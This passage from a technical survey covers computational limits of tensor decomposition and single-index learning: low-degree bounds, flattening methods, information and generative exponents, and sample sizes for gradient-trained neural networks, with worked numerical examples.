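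If r grows faster than d^(k/2), even polynomials whose degree is a small power of d do no better than always answering zero. By the usual rule of thumb for converting degree into running time, any algorithm would need time exponential in a power of d. The proof rewrites each polynomial in terms of the hidden signs because they are independent, unlike the entries of the combined "noise" components.

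An algorithm that recovers all components and their weights, when the weights may lie anywhere between 1 and 1 + δ, could also find the component with the largest weight. The result is therefore evidence that this more general decomposition is hard too, but it doesn't formally cover the original problem, in which all weights are equal.

The lower bound also has a loophole, which Wein credits Bruce Hajek with pointing out. The components a₂, …, a_r add an integer to every entry of T. With δ = 0.1, the fractional part of an entry is therefore 0.1 if the corresponding entry of a₁^⊗k is +1, and 0.9 if it is −1. These fractional parts reveal a₁ for any r. Adding Gaussian noise with variance well above one to each entry prevents this, and Wein expects the successful polynomials to tolerate noise of size up to d^(k/4), or 1,000 for k = 3 and d = 10,000. The lower bound is therefore best read as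 evidence about tensors with a little noise.

For general k, the decomposition of a random tensor is unique up to r of order d^(k−1). The gap between this limit and the low-degree threshold is a factor of d^((k−2)/2), the same as the gap in sample size for the spiked tensor. Algorithms reach the low-degree threshold for k = 3 and k = 4. For k = 5, the best polynomial-time algorithm Wein knew of worked only up to r of order d², below the predicted d^(5/2), but Wein expects that better algorithms can reach the prediction.

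### Generic components

The algorithms that reach d^(3/2) rely on the components being nearly orthogonal, which real clusters or topics often are not. A weaker assumption is that the components are generic, meaning that the algorithm must succeed for all choices of components except a set of measure zero. The uniqueness theorem, with its limit of order d², holds in this setting, but the efficient algorithms recover far fewer components.

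The tensor T is a sum of r terms a ⊗ b ⊗ c, with different vectors in each term. One way to count the terms is to arrange T into a matrix whose rank grows by a fixed amount with each term. A single d × d slice works up to r = d. In 1983, Strassen found a better arrangement, which uses three slices X, Y and Z to form the 3d × 3d matrix with block rows (0, Z, −Y), (−Z, 0, X) and (Y, −X, 0). For a single term a ⊗ b ⊗ c, this matrix is the Kronecker product of an antisymmetric 3 × 3 matrix and bcᵀ. The 3 × 3 matrix has rank 2 and bcᵀ has rank 1, so r terms give a rank of at most 2r. Since the rank of the full matrix cannot exceed 3d, we can count up to 3d/2 terms this way.

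Koszul-Young flattenings extend this to 2p + 1 slices. The side of the matrix is then d · C(2p+1, p), each term adds a rank of C(2p, p), and the limit is the ratio

d · (2p + 1)/(p + 1) = (2 − 1/(p + 1)) · d.

Kothari and colleagues proved that generic terms do not interfere with one another in these matrices, and used the count to build an algorithm that finds the components for r up to (2 − ε)d. Koiran had reached 4d/3 shortly before. The running time is polynomial for fixed ε but grows exponentially in 1/ε. Reaching 1.9d requires p = 9, which gives a matrix with more than 900 million rows when d = 10,000.

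No later algorithm appears to have raised this limit. The method uses a subroutine for finding rank-one matrices in a linear subspace. *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (Dastidar, Weicht and Wein, 2025) doubled the range in which that subroutine provably works. This helps with order-4 tensors, but at order 3 the subroutine is not what limits the number of components. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (Koiran and Oliveira, October 2025) still named only Koiran's algorithm and that of Kothari and colleagues for the overcomplete generic case.

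| Order-3 tensors | Number of components r | r for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition unique, random or generic | d² | 100,000,000 |
| Random components, Ma and colleagues, Ding and colleagues | d^(3/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Random components, Hopkins and colleagues | d^(4/3) | 215,000 |
| Generic components, Kothari and colleagues | (2 − ε)d | just under 20,000 |
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | d | 10,000 |

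The first three rows leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

Flattenings can't go much further. Kothari and colleagues show that the limit for Koszul-Young flattenings is 2d. If the matrix entries may be polynomials of a fixed degree in the entries of T, the limit is still a constant times d, at least if each term must add the same amount to the rank. Lovitz (2026), in *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier*, proves that no linear flattening can establish a lower bound above 2d − 1 on the border rank, the number of terms needed to approximate a tensor arbitrarily well. The previous barrier was near 6d. Doležálek and Michałek (2026), in *Nonlinear methods for tensors*, show that nonlinear flattenings avoid some of the known obstacles, but their results concern lower bounds on rank and don't provide a decomposition algorithm.

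Kothari and colleagues suggest that generic components may be fundamentally harder to recover than random ones. Their evidence concerns a single technique, and Wein's approach can't settle the question because it requires a probability distribution over the components. There is no such difference for order-4 tensors. Flattening the tensor into a d² × d² matrix directly gives the span of the components' squares, and algorithms can recover on the order of d² generic components, which matches the low-degree threshold for random ones. Dastidar and colleagues proved this for up to about d²/2 components, or 50 million when d = 10,000.

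## What decides how much data a single-index target requires?

A whole number called the generative exponent, k*, determines how much data a single-index target requires. It depends only on how the label y is related to the projection z = w·x. The best general polynomial-time methods need about d samples if k* is 1 or 2, and about d^(k*/2) if it is larger. Exhaustive search needs order d samples for every k*, so the two requirements differ in their power of d only when k* is at least 3.

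### The information exponent

An older exponent describes what the label reveals without any processing. Averaging y times the degree-ℓ Hermite tensor of the input gives a noisy spiked tensor of order ℓ, and its spike has strength E[y·h_ℓ(z)]. The information exponent is the lowest degree at which there is a spike at all:

ℓ* = min{ℓ ≥ 1 : E[y·h_ℓ(z)] ≠ 0}.

The exponent ℓ* goes back to Dudeja and Hsu in 2018 and to Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath in 2021. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives its value as 1 for y = z, 2 for |z| and z², and k for the Hermite polynomial h_k. Correlational methods, which may only multiply the label by functions of the input, need order d^(ℓ*/2) samples when ℓ* is at least 2, and some of them succeed with that many.

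ℓ* depends only on the average label at each value of z, but the learner sees the labels themselves and can transform them. For labels with multiplicative noise, y = ξz, the average is zero everywhere and ℓ* is infinite. Squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2, so ℓ* doesn't measure how hard the problem is.

### The generative exponent

Damian and colleagues therefore condition in the other direction. They fix the label and ask how the average of a Hermite polynomial of z differs from its usual value of zero:

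ζ_k(y) = E[h_k(z) | y],

λ_k² = E[ζ_k(y)²],

k* = min{k ≥ 1 : λ_k ≠ 0}.

The function ζ_k is the weight used in the brute-force search for single-index models, where its mean square was written a². (The λ_k are unrelated to the signal strength λ of a spiked tensor.) Each λ_k² is at most one. The sum of the λ_k² measures how far y and z are from being independent, so if the label y depends on z, some λ_k is non-zero and k* is finite.

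The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. The proof takes two lines. For any function T with finite variance,

E[T(y)·h_k(z)] = E[T(y)·ζ_k(y)].

If k < k*, then ζ_k is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for every T. If k = k*, choosing T = ζ_k makes the right-hand side λ_k², which is positive. So k* is the smallest k for which some transformation T makes the right-hand side nonzero.

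It follows that k* ≤ ℓ*, and that no further processing of the labels, random or deterministic, can lower k*. An invertible relabelling leaves k* unchanged. If the label takes only two values, every function of it has the form a·y + b, so transforming the label doesn't help and k* = ℓ*.

Researchers used label transformations before anyone defined the exponent. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) traces them to work on which targets an efficient method can learn from a fixed multiple of d samples. That work arrived at the condition that E[z² − 1 | y] must be nonzero for some labels, or λ₂ ≠ 0 in the present notation.

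### From the exponent to a sample size

Suppose w and w′ are two candidate directions with overlap m = w·w′. How similar are the data they would produce? Compare both with a null model in which y has the same distribution but is independent of x. The factor by which a pair (x, y) is more probable under w than under the null model has the Hermite expansion

1 + Σ_k ζ_k(y)·h_k(w·x).

Multiply this by the same expression for w′ and average over the null model. The average of h_j(w·x)·h_k(w′·x) is m^k when j = k and zero otherwise, which leaves

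1 + Σ_k λ_k² m^k.

The sum starts at k = k*. Two random directions have an overlap of about d^(−1/2), so its first non-zero term, of order λ_k*²·d^(−k*/2), dominates. For n independent samples the average is the n-th power of this expression, or roughly

exp(n·λ_k*²·m^k*).

The second-moment calculation for the spiked tensor gave exp(λ²d·t^k), where t is the overlap of a pair. The formula here is the same, with n in place of λ²d and k* as the tensor's order. Rare pairs with a large overlap determined the statistical limit for the spiked tensor. The limit for efficient algorithms comes from typical pairs, because their exponent reaches order one only when n is about d^(k*/2). At d = 1,000, a typical overlap is 0.03. With 10,000 samples, the exponent is then about 10·λ₂² for a target with k* = 2 but only 0.01·λ₄² for one with k* = 4.

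Looking only at typical pairs is a heuristic, but Damian and colleagues support it by proving that statistical query and low-degree algorithms need on the order of d^(k*/2) samples. Lattice methods need fewer samples on certain noiseless targets.

For k* = 1 the formula would give √d, but the statistical limit of order d still applies to recovering w.

### Two targets at d = 1,000

The fourth Hermite polynomial, y = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, is uncorrelated with h₁, h₂ and h₃, so ℓ* = 4. A correlational method therefore needs on the order of d² samples, or a million when d = 1,000. But y exceeds 3/√24, or about 0.61, only when z² > 6, which happens in about 1.4% of samples. If the learner keeps only those samples, the average of z² − 1 is above 5 instead of zero, and the average of xxᵀ − I has a spike in the direction w. Squaring the labels also works, since E[y²·h₂(z)] = 4√2. The target is even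 in z, so the average of z is zero at every label, and k* is therefore 2 rather than 1. Order d samples are enough, which is a thousand here, up to a constant.

The target y = z²·exp(−z²) also has ℓ* = 4, and here no transformation helps. Write s = z². The function s·exp(−s) rises from zero to 1/e at s = 1 and then falls, so every label between 0 and 1/e comes from two values of s, one below 1 and one above. To find their conditional probabilities, divide the Gaussian density at z by the slope of the target there. The density is proportional to exp(−s/2) and the slope has size 2√s·|1 − s|·exp(−s). The ratio is proportional to

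exp(s/2) / (√s·|1 − s|) = 1 / (√y·|1 − s|).

Both values of s share the same y, so their weights are proportional to 1/|1 − s|. In the conditional average of s − 1, the smaller value contributes −1 and the larger contributes +1, so they cancel.

For example, the label 0.2 comes from z² ≈ 0.26 with probability 0.68 and from z² ≈ 2.54 with probability 0.32. The average of z² given this label is 1, the same as without the label. This is true for every label, so λ₂ = 0. By symmetry, λ₁ and λ₃ are also zero.

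The fourth degree does carry information. If a and b are the distances of the two values of s from 1, their conditional variance is ab, and a short calculation gives

ζ₄(y) = (ab − 2)/√24.

Near the maximal label, both distances shrink to zero and ζ₄ is about −0.41, but ζ₄ is positive for very small labels, so k* = 4. Evaluating the average numerically gives λ₄² ≈ 0.23. An efficient algorithm needs on the order of d² samples, or a million, although about a thousand samples contain enough information.

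### Polynomial targets

The trick with large labels works for every polynomial. A polynomial is monotone on each side once z is far enough from zero, so a very large label (or a very negative one, depending on the leading coefficient) can only come from z far from zero.

If the degree is odd, a label above a high threshold means that z lies beyond some point on one particular side. The average of z over those samples is not zero, so k* = 1. For example, the third Hermite polynomial, y = (z³ − 3z)/√6, exceeds 0.82 only if z > 2. Averaging the inputs x with such labels gives a vector that points towards w.

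If the degree is even, a high threshold selects the samples with z > p or z < −q, where p and q are large numbers. All of these samples have z² far above 1, so k* is at most 2. They contribute γ(p) − γ(q) to the average of z, where γ is the Gaussian density, and this difference is zero only if p = q. If p = q at every high threshold, the polynomial takes the same values at z and −z for infinitely many z, so it must be even. Therefore k* = 2 for even polynomials and k* = 1 for all others.

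According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Chen and Meka (2020) used a nonlinear transformation to learn polynomial targets from order d samples, up to logarithmic factors. The polynomial's degree affects only the constant factor, but a threshold that only a small fraction of samples pass can make that constant large.

| Target | ℓ* | k* | Correlational methods, d = 1,000 | Best general efficient methods, d = 1,000 |
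|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| \|z\| | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ξz, independent noise ξ | ∞ | 2 | impossible | 1,000 |
| h₃(z) | 3 | 1 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sample sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

### The partial-trace algorithm

Damian and colleagues gave an algorithm that reaches d^(k*/2) for every k*. It turns the data into a noisy spiked tensor of order k = k* and then uses the partial trace, which for spiked tensors is the simplest method with the right threshold:

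1. Replace each label y by T(y), a version of ζ_k(y) cut off at large values and scaled to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Average T(y) times the Hermite tensor of x over half of the samples, setting pairs of indices equal and summing until only a matrix (even k) or a vector (odd k) remains.
3. Take the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, or the normalised vector, as a first estimate of w.
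4. For k ≥ 3, improve it by power iteration, with fresh samples in every step.

The program never has to build the tensor. For k = 4, the matrix in step 2 is the average of

T(y)·[(‖x‖² − d − 4)·xxᵀ − (‖x‖² − d − 2)·I] / √24.

Without the factor ‖x‖² − d, the method would average T(y)·(xxᵀ − I), and that average does not depend on w because λ₂ is zero. The squared length ‖x‖² includes z² as one of its d terms, so multiplying by the factor brings in z⁴, which is correlated with the label. The expected matrix is then β·wwᵀ, where β = E[T(y)·h₄(z)].

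The price is noise. At d = 1,000, the squared length of an input varies by about 45, and z² accounts for very little of that. Each matrix entry therefore has a fluctuation of about √(d/12) per sample, times the typical size of T(y). After averaging n samples, the noise behaves like a symmetric random matrix with norm

2·√(E[T²]/12)·d/√n.

As in the spiked matrix, the signal emerges when β exceeds half of this norm, so the transition lies at

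n = d²·E[T²]/(12β²).

With T = ζ₄, both β and E[T²] equal λ₄², and the formula becomes d²/(12λ₄²). For the target z²·exp(−z²), this is about 0.36·d², or 360,000 samples at d = 1,000.

Treating the noise as Gaussian needs justification, because the entries of the original tensor are correlated and have heavy tails. In the example with n = 360,000, a single sample adds about 0.6 times its transformed label to the average score in the direction of its own input, which is comparable with the whole signal of 0.23. The same sample adds only about 0.025 times its label to the contracted matrix. Damian and colleagues proved that for even k ≥ 4 the eigenvalues of the contracted matrix behave as if the noise were Gaussian. They had no proof for the eigenvectors, so they checked them by simulation with d = 4,096 and labels ζ₄(z²·exp(−z²)), where the predicted transition is at about 6 million samples.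 Over ten random runs at each sample size, the median top eigenvalue and its eigenvector's median correlation with w followed the prediction for a spiked matrix, in which the squared correlation is 0.5 at twice the transition sample size and 0.9 at ten times.

For odd k, the first estimate is much weaker. When k = 3, it is the average of T(y)·(‖x‖² − d − 2)·x, up to a constant factor. With order d^(3/2) samples its correlation with w is about d^(−1/4), or 0.18 at d = 1,000, compared with 0.03 for a random vector. Power iteration then takes over. From a correlation α, a step at least doubles the correlation if it has on the order of

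d / α^(2k−4)

samples. At α = d^(−1/4) this is exactly d^(k/2). Every doubling of α cuts the requirement by a factor of four or more, so the algorithm can halve the batch of samples from step to step and still finish with a total of order d^(k/2).

The full guarantee is that the output ŵ satisfies (ŵ·w)² ≥ 1 − ε², except with a probability that vanishes faster than any power of 1/d, once n exceeds a constant times

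d^(k/2)/λ_k² + d/(λ_k²ε²),

up to powers of log(1/λ_k). The first term is the cost of finding the direction and the second that of sharpening it. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the second term is the smaller one unless ε is below about 0.03. Each sample takes order d operations, so the running time is about d^(k/2+1), or a billion operations in this case, and apart from the data the program stores only a few vectors of length d.

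Damian and colleagues suggest that the constant could be improved by multiplying the Hermite tensors of several samples together before contracting. This should lower the required n but take more computation, much as higher levels of the Kikuchi hierarchy do for spiked tensors. They left the analysis open. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach the same power of d by gradient training of a two-layer network.

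### When the form of the target is unknown

Computing ζ_k requires the exact distribution of y given z, which a learner rarely knows, but any transformation of y that is correlated with ζ_k also works. Damian and colleagues therefore draw a random polynomial of y, truncate it at large values, and run the algorithm for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They keep the direction that best fits held-out data. Under a mild condition on ζ_k, the random polynomial works with high probability, and not knowing the distribution increases the amount of data needed by only a constant factor.

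Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, avoid choosing a transformation at all. Their method compares samples in pairs. Let φ(x) be the Hermite tensor of x, arranged as a matrix with d rows and d^(k−1) columns, and let K(y, y′) be a standard similarity function that is large when two labels are close. They compute the leading eigenvectors of the average of

K(yᵢ, yⱼ)·φ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ

over all pairs of different samples. This amounts to using infinitely many label transformations at once, and it needs order d^(k/2) samples. Leaving out the pairs with i = j matters. With them, the requirement would rise to d^((2k−1)/3), which for k = 4 and d = 1,000 means ten million samples and not one million.

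### Are targets with k* above 2 too special to matter?

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) object in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that, except for parity-like problems, targets with k* above 2 are typically fine-tuned. They call these targets unstable because a small change usually brings k* back to 1 or 2. They consider it better to classify targets by symmetry. Targets without symmetry typically have k* = 1 and even targets k* = 2, and an efficient method can learn both kinds from order d samples.

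The cancellation in z²·exp(−z²) suggests that large exponents are fragile. It must hold at every label, and it does so only because the exponential in the target happens to match the one in the Gaussian density. Damian, Lee and Bruna, who call models with large exponents brittle, proved more generally that for any non-constant target σ with finite variance, the stretched target σ(cz) has an exponent of at most 2 for almost every factor c. Such a stretch occurs whenever the variance of the inputs differs slightly from the assumed value.

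How much does a small stretch help in practice? Put c = 1 + ε in the worked example. Repeating the calculation of the conditional weights gives, to first order,

λ₂² ≈ 12ε²·λ₄².

The second-degree average now carries signal and needs on the order of d/λ₂² samples, while the fourth-degree average needs d²/λ₄². Using the second-degree average therefore reduces the number of samples by a factor of order ε²d. At d = 1,000, a 1% stretch gives no reduction and a 10% stretch gives roughly a factor of ten. At d = 1,000,000, a 1% stretch already gives a factor of about 100. The collapse to k* = 2 thus applies when d is large and the perturbation is held fixed. At any given d, targets within about 1/√d of a fine-tuned one are just as hard in practice.

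Smooth targets can also be hard. Damian and colleagues proved that for every k there is a smooth, bounded function σ such that y = σ(z) has k* = k. Their construction starts from k values of z near the roots of h_k. With suitable probabilities, these points give every polynomial of degree below k the same average as a Gaussian variable does. As the label changes, the points move at speeds that preserve this property, and their paths define σ. (For z²·exp(−z²), the corresponding points are the four values of z that share a label.) Adding Gaussian noise to the label reduces λ_k but leaves k* unchanged. Large exponents therefore don't require jumps or noiseless labels. The construction does not show that they can arise without fine-tuning, because it enforces the cancellations by design.

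With two-valued labels the cancellation is much less of a coincidence, because there are only two labels to check. Let the label record whether |z| lies between two numbers p and q. The averages of z and z³ vanish by symmetry, and the average of z² − 1 vanishes if

p·exp(−p²/2) = q·exp(−q²/2).

This equation has two unknowns, and p = 0.51 with q = 1.59 solves it. The target with these values has k* = 4, but if only one end of the band moves, the equation no longer holds.

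Parities are the strongest reply. Their label is the sign of a product z₁z₂⋯z_r of projections onto r orthogonal directions. For r > 1 this is no longer a single-index model, but the definition of k* extends to it. Given any r − 1 of the projections, the remaining one is equally likely to have either sign, and so is the label. The label is therefore independent of any r − 1 of the projections, and Damian, Lee and Bruna show that k* = r. This follows from a symmetry under sign changes, just as k* ≥ 2 does for even targets, without requiring exact numerical cancellation.

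Even a parity is hard to learn only if its directions are close to orthogonal, because the result on stretched inputs also covers general linear distortions. But here too, rough orthogonality is enough. If three directions have overlaps of size ε, the label has a correlation of order ε with single projections, and using it takes about d/ε² samples. Random directions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so using this correlation would take d² samples, more than the d^(3/2) that the parity itself requires.

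## Do neural networks trained by gradient descent reach the efficient sample size?

Some specially designed training procedures reach the efficient sample size. Chen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can find the hidden direction w from about d^(k*/2) samples for every generative exponent k* ≥ 2, and from about d samples if k* = 1. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, though in simulations it needs fewer samples than the limit suggested by older theory.

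A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(u₁·x) + a₂σ(u₂·x) + … ,

where σ is a fixed non-linear function, the activation. A common choice is ReLU, which is max(0, t). Each term is a neuron with its own weight vector uⱼ. The hard part of training is turning some of these vectors towards w, because after that only a function of one variable remains to be fitted. A network whose first layer barely moves behaves like a kernel method, and Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, put the cost of such methods at about d^q samples for a polynomial target of degree q.

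### One pass over the data

Take a single neuron f(x) = σ(u·x), where u has length one and overlap m = u·w with the hidden direction. On a sample (x, y), the gradient of the squared error is, up to a factor of 2,

−y·σ′(u·x)·x + f(x)·σ′(u·x)·x.

Only the first term contains the label. If the sample is fresh, u does not depend on it, so the step amounts to a noisy correlational query. On average, the step moves u towards w by an amount proportional to m^(ℓ*−1), where ℓ* is the information exponent.

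Single-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one small step per sample and then discards the sample. With step size η, each step adds about η·m^(ℓ*−1) to the overlap. It also adds a random vector of length about η√d, and rescaling u to length one afterwards shrinks the overlap by about η²d·m. For the gain to exceed the loss, η must be below m^(ℓ*−2)/d. At a random start, where m is about d^(−1/2), this is d^(−ℓ*/2). For ℓ* ≥ 3, doubling the overlap then takes about

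m^(−(ℓ*−2)) / η = d^(ℓ*−1)

steps, and each step uses up a sample. With ℓ* = 3 and d = 1,000, the step size is about 0.00003 and the search takes about a million samples.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, proved that this is the right order. Training needs on the order of d samples for ℓ* = 1, d log d for ℓ* = 2 and d^(ℓ*−1) for larger exponents. Slightly more suffices, and with much less the overlap stays near zero. Their proof assumes that the expected loss falls steadily as the overlap grows from 0 to 1. Once the overlap has reached a constant, the rest of training takes only order d samples, so for ℓ* ≥ 2 the initial search uses nearly all the data.

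In 2023, Damian and others reduced the required sample size to d^(ℓ*/2) for ℓ* ≥ 2 by smoothing the loss over a neighbourhood of u, much as one can smooth the score of a spiked tensor. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* reaches this sample size without explicit smoothing. Its method runs Langevin dynamics on a fixed data set and averages the path over time. For odd exponents, it adds a final run of SGD on fresh samples.

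The correlational lower bound is also d^(ℓ*/2). Lee and colleagues describe it as requiring the learner either to make exponentially many queries or to get answers with an error of at most about d^(−ℓ*/4). An average over n samples has an error of about n^(−1/2), so n must be at least about d^(ℓ*/2). In 2023, Abbe and others conjectured that SGD on the squared error could not beat this bound even if it reused its data. But the link between SGD and correlational queries is only heuristic, because sampling errors are not chosen by an adversary and a reused sample is no longer independent of the weights.

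### Two steps on the same sample

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of reuse with a neuron that starts at u = 0 and takes two steps of size η on one sample. Keep only the part of the gradient that contains the label. The first step gives u = ησ′(0)·y·x. The neuron's input on this sample is now u·x = ησ′(0)‖x‖²·y, so the second step adds

η·y·σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²·y)·x.

Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step size of order 1/d makes the argument of σ′ a moderate multiple of y. σ′ therefore applies a non-linear function to the label, even though the loss is still the squared error. Expanding σ′ in powers of its argument gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on. For the target y = h₃(z), the label is uncorrelated with z, but the average of y³·z is about 22. If σ has a non-zero third derivative at zero, the second step contains y³, and the relevant exponent falls from 3 to 1.

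In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found this effect in gradient descent that uses the same batch of order d samples at every step. The first step makes what they call "hidden progress". The weights gain no overlap with w, but the neuron's input on each training sample shifts by an amount that depends on that sample's label. The other samples in the batch also shift this input by a random amount of similar size. In the second step, the label-dependent shift produces an overlap with w that does not vanish as d grows.

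Their theorem covers targets for which some polynomial of the label correlates with z. This excludes even targets, where no fixed number of steps suffices because w and −w give the same labels. Their simulations used d = 5,000, a batch of 15,000 samples and one ReLU neuron, averaged over 32 runs. For the third Hermite polynomial, reusing the batch gave a clear overlap after two steps, while fresh batches gave none. Both methods failed for the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is even.

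Targets that are even polynomials need more steps, because the overlap has to grow by repeated multiplication from its random initial value. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) proved that processing one sample at a time, and using each sample twice, achieves weak recovery for every polynomial target from about d·log² d samples. The double step has parallels in practice. They point out that some optimisers, such as sharpness-aware minimisation, also evaluate two gradients on the same data, and that real data sets contain near-duplicates.

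Lee and colleagues independently proved a similar result and also showed that the prediction error becomes small. Their main step is to prove that, for every polynomial target, some power of the label has information exponent at most 2, or 1 if the target is not even. A high power gives most weight to the largest labels, so it acts much like the threshold that selects large labels. For targets with k* ≥ 3, their method needs about d^(k*−1) samples, which is the single-pass rate with k* in place of ℓ*.

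Their proof covers a modified form of training in which each neuron has a random polynomial as its activation. The first layer trains alone, taking two steps on each fresh sample, and after each pair of steps the weights move only part of the way to their new position. The second layer is then fitted on new data. However, their simulation was close to ordinary training. They trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on the target h₃(z) and averaged over ten runs. Gradient descent on one fixed batch, with 16,384 steps of size 1/d, reached a low test error from roughly d samples. Single-pass SGD with batches of eight did not even achieve weak recovery with order d² samples.

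### The size of the first step

Reuse helps only if the first of the two steps is large enough. In the formula above, a small η makes the argument of σ′ small, so the higher powers of y almost disappear. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, found that the sample size depends on k* if the first step is of order 1/d, but returns to the single-pass value d^(ℓ*−1) if the step is much smaller.

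They also found that the two steps can be on different layers. Their alternating SGD first updates the second-layer weight a with step size η, then uses the new a to update u on the same sample. The new a contains y, so the update of u contains y². For y = h₃(z), squaring lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, and the method needs about d/η² or d² samples, whichever is smaller. With d = 1,000, this is about 1,000 samples for η = 1 and 100,000 for η = 0.1, and below η ≈ 0.03 the method is no better than single-pass SGD. A simulation with d = 50 and one neuron showed both regimes, with the number of samples needed for a correlation of 0.5 staying constant up to a critical η and then falling like 1/η².

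This may explain why, as Tsiolis and colleagues note, the best known guarantees for gradient flow on the squared error still depend on ℓ*, even though gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, continuously reuses the whole data set. Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on a fixed data set to benefit from reuse as well, but neither group has proved whether it does.

### Other losses and perturbed targets

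Single-pass SGD can also escape the correlational limit with a different loss. Suppose the loss is ρ(y − f(x)) and the network's output is still small. The gradient is then about

−ρ′(y)·σ′(u·x)·x,

so the derivative of the loss transforms the label. For the squared error, ρ′(y) is proportional to y and nothing changes. For the absolute error |y − f(x)|, it is the sign of y. If y = h₃(z), the average of sign(y)·z is about −0.44, so a very common loss already lowers the exponent from 3 to 1. Tsiolis and colleagues credit Joshi and others (2024) with showing that a change of loss can replace the reuse of data.

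A third way to get around a large ℓ* is to change the target. Defilippis and colleagues cite work by Cornacchia and others (2025) on small perturbations that remove the obstacle. For example, the target h₃(z) + εz has ℓ* = 1 for any ε ≠ 0. The signal at degree 1 has strength ε, so single-pass SGD needs about d/ε² samples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 samples, compared with a million for h₃ alone. Unlike a new loss, the perturbation makes the problem itself easier. It shows that a small change to the target can lower ℓ*, but it doesn't help a learner whose data come from the unperturbed target.

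### Reaching d^(k*/2) for every target

None of these methods reaches d^(k*/2) in general. The table compares them with the procedure of Chen and colleagues for two targets at d = 1,000, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. No entry can be below d.

| Training method | Sample size | h₃(z), with ℓ* = 3 and k* = 1 | z²·exp(−z²), with ℓ* = k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass SGD, squared error | d^(ℓ*−1) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
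| Smoothed loss | d^(ℓ*/2) | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Each sample used twice | d^(k*−1) | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Changed loss and perturbed weights | d^(k*/2) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Chen and colleagues combine a label transformation with a form of smoothing. Their network has a number of neurons proportional to log d. The second-layer weights are all equal, extremely small and frozen, so that the neurons don't influence one another. The activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree k*. Every training step has four parts:

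1. Draw a fresh batch of about d^(k*/2) samples, or about d if k* = 1.
2. Make many perturbed copies of each neuron's weight vector u. A copy is a random unit vector plus roughly d^(−1/4) times u, rescaled to length one.
3. Compute the gradient for every copy and every sample, subtract a bias term and take the average.
4. Rescale the average to length one, add a fixed multiple of it (more than 2) to u, and rescale u.

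When k* = 4 and d = 1,000, the copies reduce the number of samples needed from a billion to a million. With a single weight vector, the gradient on one sample is mostly noise of length about √d, or 32. The copies are nearly orthogonal to one another, and the activation has no component below degree 4, so their noise is nearly uncorrelated. Averaging over enough copies reduces the noise by a factor of d^(3/4), or about 180. The signal also shrinks, by a factor of d^(1/4), or about 6, because each copy retains only part of the neuron's overlap with w. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √d. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so it falls by a factor of d.

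In the proof, the overlap grows by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches about d^(−1/4), then grows faster, so order log d steps are enough. At the end, a constant fraction of the neurons have a correlation with w that tends to one as d grows. For k* ≥ 3, this correlation is guaranteed to be within order d^(−1/8) of one, up to logarithms. Since d^(−1/8) is still about 0.4 at d = 1,000, the guarantee is strong only in very high dimensions.

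The loss has to turn the label into something correlated with the function ζ_k*(y). Any fixed loss fails to do this for some targets, so Chen and colleagues choose the loss at random. They replace each label by its rank in the label distribution, which can be estimated from data, and let the derivative of the loss be a random mixture of a few low-frequency sine and cosine waves of that rank. This works with probability one if ζ_k*, written as a function of the rank, has a component at one of those frequencies. The method doesn't require knowing how y depends on z, but it does require knowing k* to choose the activation. For labels with finitely many values, the procedure instead assigns a random number to each value, and the update is no longer derived from a loss.

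Each neuron has about d^((k*+1)/2) copies, or 30 million for k* = 4 and d = 1,000. Each step therefore requires about 3 × 10^13 gradient evaluations per neuron. The partial-trace algorithm needs about a billion elementary operations for the same problem.

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on y = z²·exp(−z²) plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. They used 15 neurons, 500 copies of each neuron and 24 steps, with d between 32 and 499, batches of 5,000 to 3 million samples, and 25 runs per setting. The batch size needed for a fixed accuracy grew as d to a power between 1.82 and 1.97, close to the predicted 2. Their fitted line for an average correlation of 0.7 gives about 500,000 samples per batch at d = 100. The runs used far fewer copies than the theorem requires, which suggests that the theoretical number is larger than necessary. But this target has ℓ* = k*, and the simulation used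 the untransformed label, so the results support perturbing the weights but don't test the random loss.

### Sparse directions

If only s of the d entries of w are non-zero and s is much smaller than √d, a variant of the procedure needs about s^(k*) samples. For d = 10,000, s = 20 and k* = 4, that is 160,000 samples, compared with 100 million for the general procedure. Chen and colleagues also proved a statistical query lower bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. The two sample sizes are equal at s = √d, and the general procedure applies to denser directions.

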